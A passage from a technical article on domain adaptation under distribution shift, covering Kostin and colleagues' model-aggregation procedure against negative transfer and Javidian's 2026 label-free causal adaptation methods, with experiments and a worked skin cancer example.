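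Averaging the two models avoids the problem. With squared error, the risk of the average is the mean of the two risks minus a quarter of the mean squared distance between the predictions, which is 0.25 here. The average therefore has lower risk than either model, and there is no need to find out which is better. Model aggregation methods use this fact. They weight the candidates by how well they fit the labels, and the resulting predictor's risk exceeds that of the best candidate by at most the order of log(M)/n_Q.

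The advantage is smaller if one candidate is almost the best linear model. A gap of 0.01 then means that the predictions typically differ by only 0.1, and 400 labels are enough for a standard error of 0.01. Ordinary selection also works with a gap of order 1/n_Q in that case, and Kostin and colleagues' guarantee is strongest there too.

### Avoiding negative transfer

Negative transfer means that using source data makes the result worse than training on the target labels alone. Kostin and colleagues' procedure guards against it before it combines any candidates:

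1. Train every candidate on the source data, and split the target labels into two halves.
2. Fit a target-only model to one half. Discard each candidate whose predictions are further from this model's, in mean squared distance, than a threshold of order d/n_Q. If no candidate is left, return the target-only model.
3. Use the other half to combine the remaining candidates by aggregation. Discard those whose predictions are further than a threshold of order log(M)/n_Q from the combined model's, where M now counts only the remaining candidates.
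4. Repeat step 3 until it discards nothing more, then return the combined model. If a round would discard every candidate, return the one closest to the combined model.

Step 2 works because the target-only model is within order d/n_Q of the best linear model, so any candidate close to it has an excess risk of the same order. The "no worse" guarantee holds only up to a constant factor. With the smallest threshold that the theorem allows, the bound in the proof is 18 times the usual bound for target-only regression.

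### What the guarantee requires

The theory covers linear regression with squared error and bounded variables, and Kostin and colleagues leave other kinds of model to future work. The theorem holds for any collection of feature sets, so the list doesn't have to come from a diagram. If the mechanism behind the outcome has changed and every candidate is poor, the result is still about as good as learning from the target data alone.

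The source data must be plentiful, because each candidate's estimation error has to be smaller than the gaps. When some candidates are poor, this error is of order √(d/n_P), where d is the number of features and n_P is the number of source examples. With 20 features, 100 target labels and two candidates, bringing the error below log(2)/100 takes over 400,000 source examples, ignoring constants. With 200 target labels, it takes four times as many.

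The inputs must not shift too much either. The bound depends on the largest ratio, over all linear combinations of the inputs, of the mean square in the target to the mean square in the source. If this ratio is 100, errors from the limited source data can become up to 100 times as large. A large shift can therefore make the good candidates less accurate, even though it makes bad ones easier to recognise.

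### Tests on real data

Kostin and colleagues tested the procedure on a light tunnel, a physical device with a light source, two polarisers and several sensors, whose causal structure is known. They predicted one sensor's reading in a dataset of nine variables, with three source environments of 10,000 examples each and a target environment with a strong shift. Over 50 runs, the model trained on the pooled source data had the highest target error. Anchor regression, a method designed for shifts of limited size, had the second highest, and invariant causal prediction had the third. The procedure had a low error with few labels, and did better than ordinary selection as the number of labels grew.

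In a second test, they predicted brightness from photographs taken inside the tunnel. They represented each photograph with 512 CLIP features and trained 21 candidate models by applying ERM, IRM and group DRO to each of the seven possible combinations of three source environments. The three methods produced very similar models, all with high target error. Ordinary selection showed negative transfer even though the target-only model was among its candidates. The new procedure did not, but these results are averages over only five runs.

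Data on ten genes show that invariance tests may contribute little outside a laboratory device. Invariant causal prediction rejected every feature set, which Kostin and colleagues attribute to the many genes missing from the data and possibly to non-linear relations. They had to use all 512 subsets of the nine predictor genes as candidates, so causal knowledge did not narrow the choice. They tried between 5 and 60 target labels and had only 62 target examples left for measuring the error.

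The tunnel and gene experiments both use target environments with strong shifts, where the theory predicts the largest benefit. The procedure also has two thresholds, which Kostin and colleagues set from an estimate of the noise. This choice worked best but does not ensure that the theorem's conditions hold.

### Adapting without labels in a known graph

Two other methods from 2026 use no target labels but rely on stronger causal assumptions. Both predict a variable that appears in the source data but not in the target data.

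Javidian (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models*, assumes a known causal diagram, linear relations and normal noise. In the main case, only the mechanism behind the missing outcome has changed. The algorithm first fits every mechanism to the source data. It then estimates each missing outcome in the target from all the observed variables, adjusts the outcome's mechanism to fit these estimates, and repeats, holding all other mechanisms fixed. For example, if the outcome is a disease and a symptom is 3 higher in the target than the causes predict, the algorithm's estimate of the disease rises by 3, because the method assumes that the disease still produces the symptom as before. Javidian proves that the estimates converge if the source model is a close enough starting point and the observed variables contain enough information about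 the outcome. If the outcome has no observed effects, unlabelled data cannot show how its mechanism has changed.

In a simulation with seven variables, Javidian changed the outcome's mechanism. The mean absolute error was 6.15 for a model fitted to the source and 1.04 for the new algorithm. Most of this improvement probably comes from the algorithm's use of two effects of the outcome as predictors, rather than from adaptation. The source model seems to use only the causes, since its error when the mechanism stays the same is 0.80, which is what one gets by predicting from the causes alone. By our calculation from the simulation's equations, a source model that used those two effects without adapting would have an error of about 1.03 after the change. Full adaptation would have reduced it to about 0.33.

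*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026), also by Javidian, instead uses the outcome's Markov blanket, which consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Given the blanket, no other variable helps predict the outcome. The method compresses the blanket into a few numbers and predicts from those. For a single outcome in a linear model with normal noise, this is the same as ordinary linear regression on the blanket. In place of labels, the method assumes that the distribution of the outcome given the blanket is the same in source and target, which is covariate shift with the blanket as input.

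Under this assumption, the target excess risk is at most the source excess risk multiplied by the largest importance weight. For normally distributed inputs whose mean has shifted, that weight is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing, though the method can still do well. On data simulated from a network of 64 genes and traits, Javidian shifted the distributions of three genes and hid one trait. Blanket regression explained 57% of the trait's variance in the target, while a network fitted to the source did slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone.

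In the skin cancer model, the results depend heavily on which assumption is true. The cancer's blanket contains all four features, so blanket regression is the same as the all-features model. The table gives mean squared errors after 3 is added to one part of the model, assuming normal noise and unlimited data.

| What is 3 higher in the target | Blanket regression | Both causes and MT | Adapting only the cancer's mechanism |
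|---|---|---|---|
| The causes | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The symptom MC | 1.33 | 0.50 | 2.58 |
| The cancer, given its causes | 1.33 | 2.75 | 0.33 |

When MC changes, adapting the wrong mechanism is worse than not adapting. The algorithm attributes half of the rise in MC to the cancer, so it overestimates the cancer by 1.5 on average.

When both symptoms are recorded, an analyst could notice the mistake, because a change in the cancer would raise MT as well. If MC were the only recorded symptom, the last two rows would have identical unlabelled data, but a few labels would distinguish them. The cancer value minus the sum of its causes averages 0 in one row and 3 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1, so one labelled patient is enough to identify the right row 93% of the time, and three are enough 99.5% of the time.
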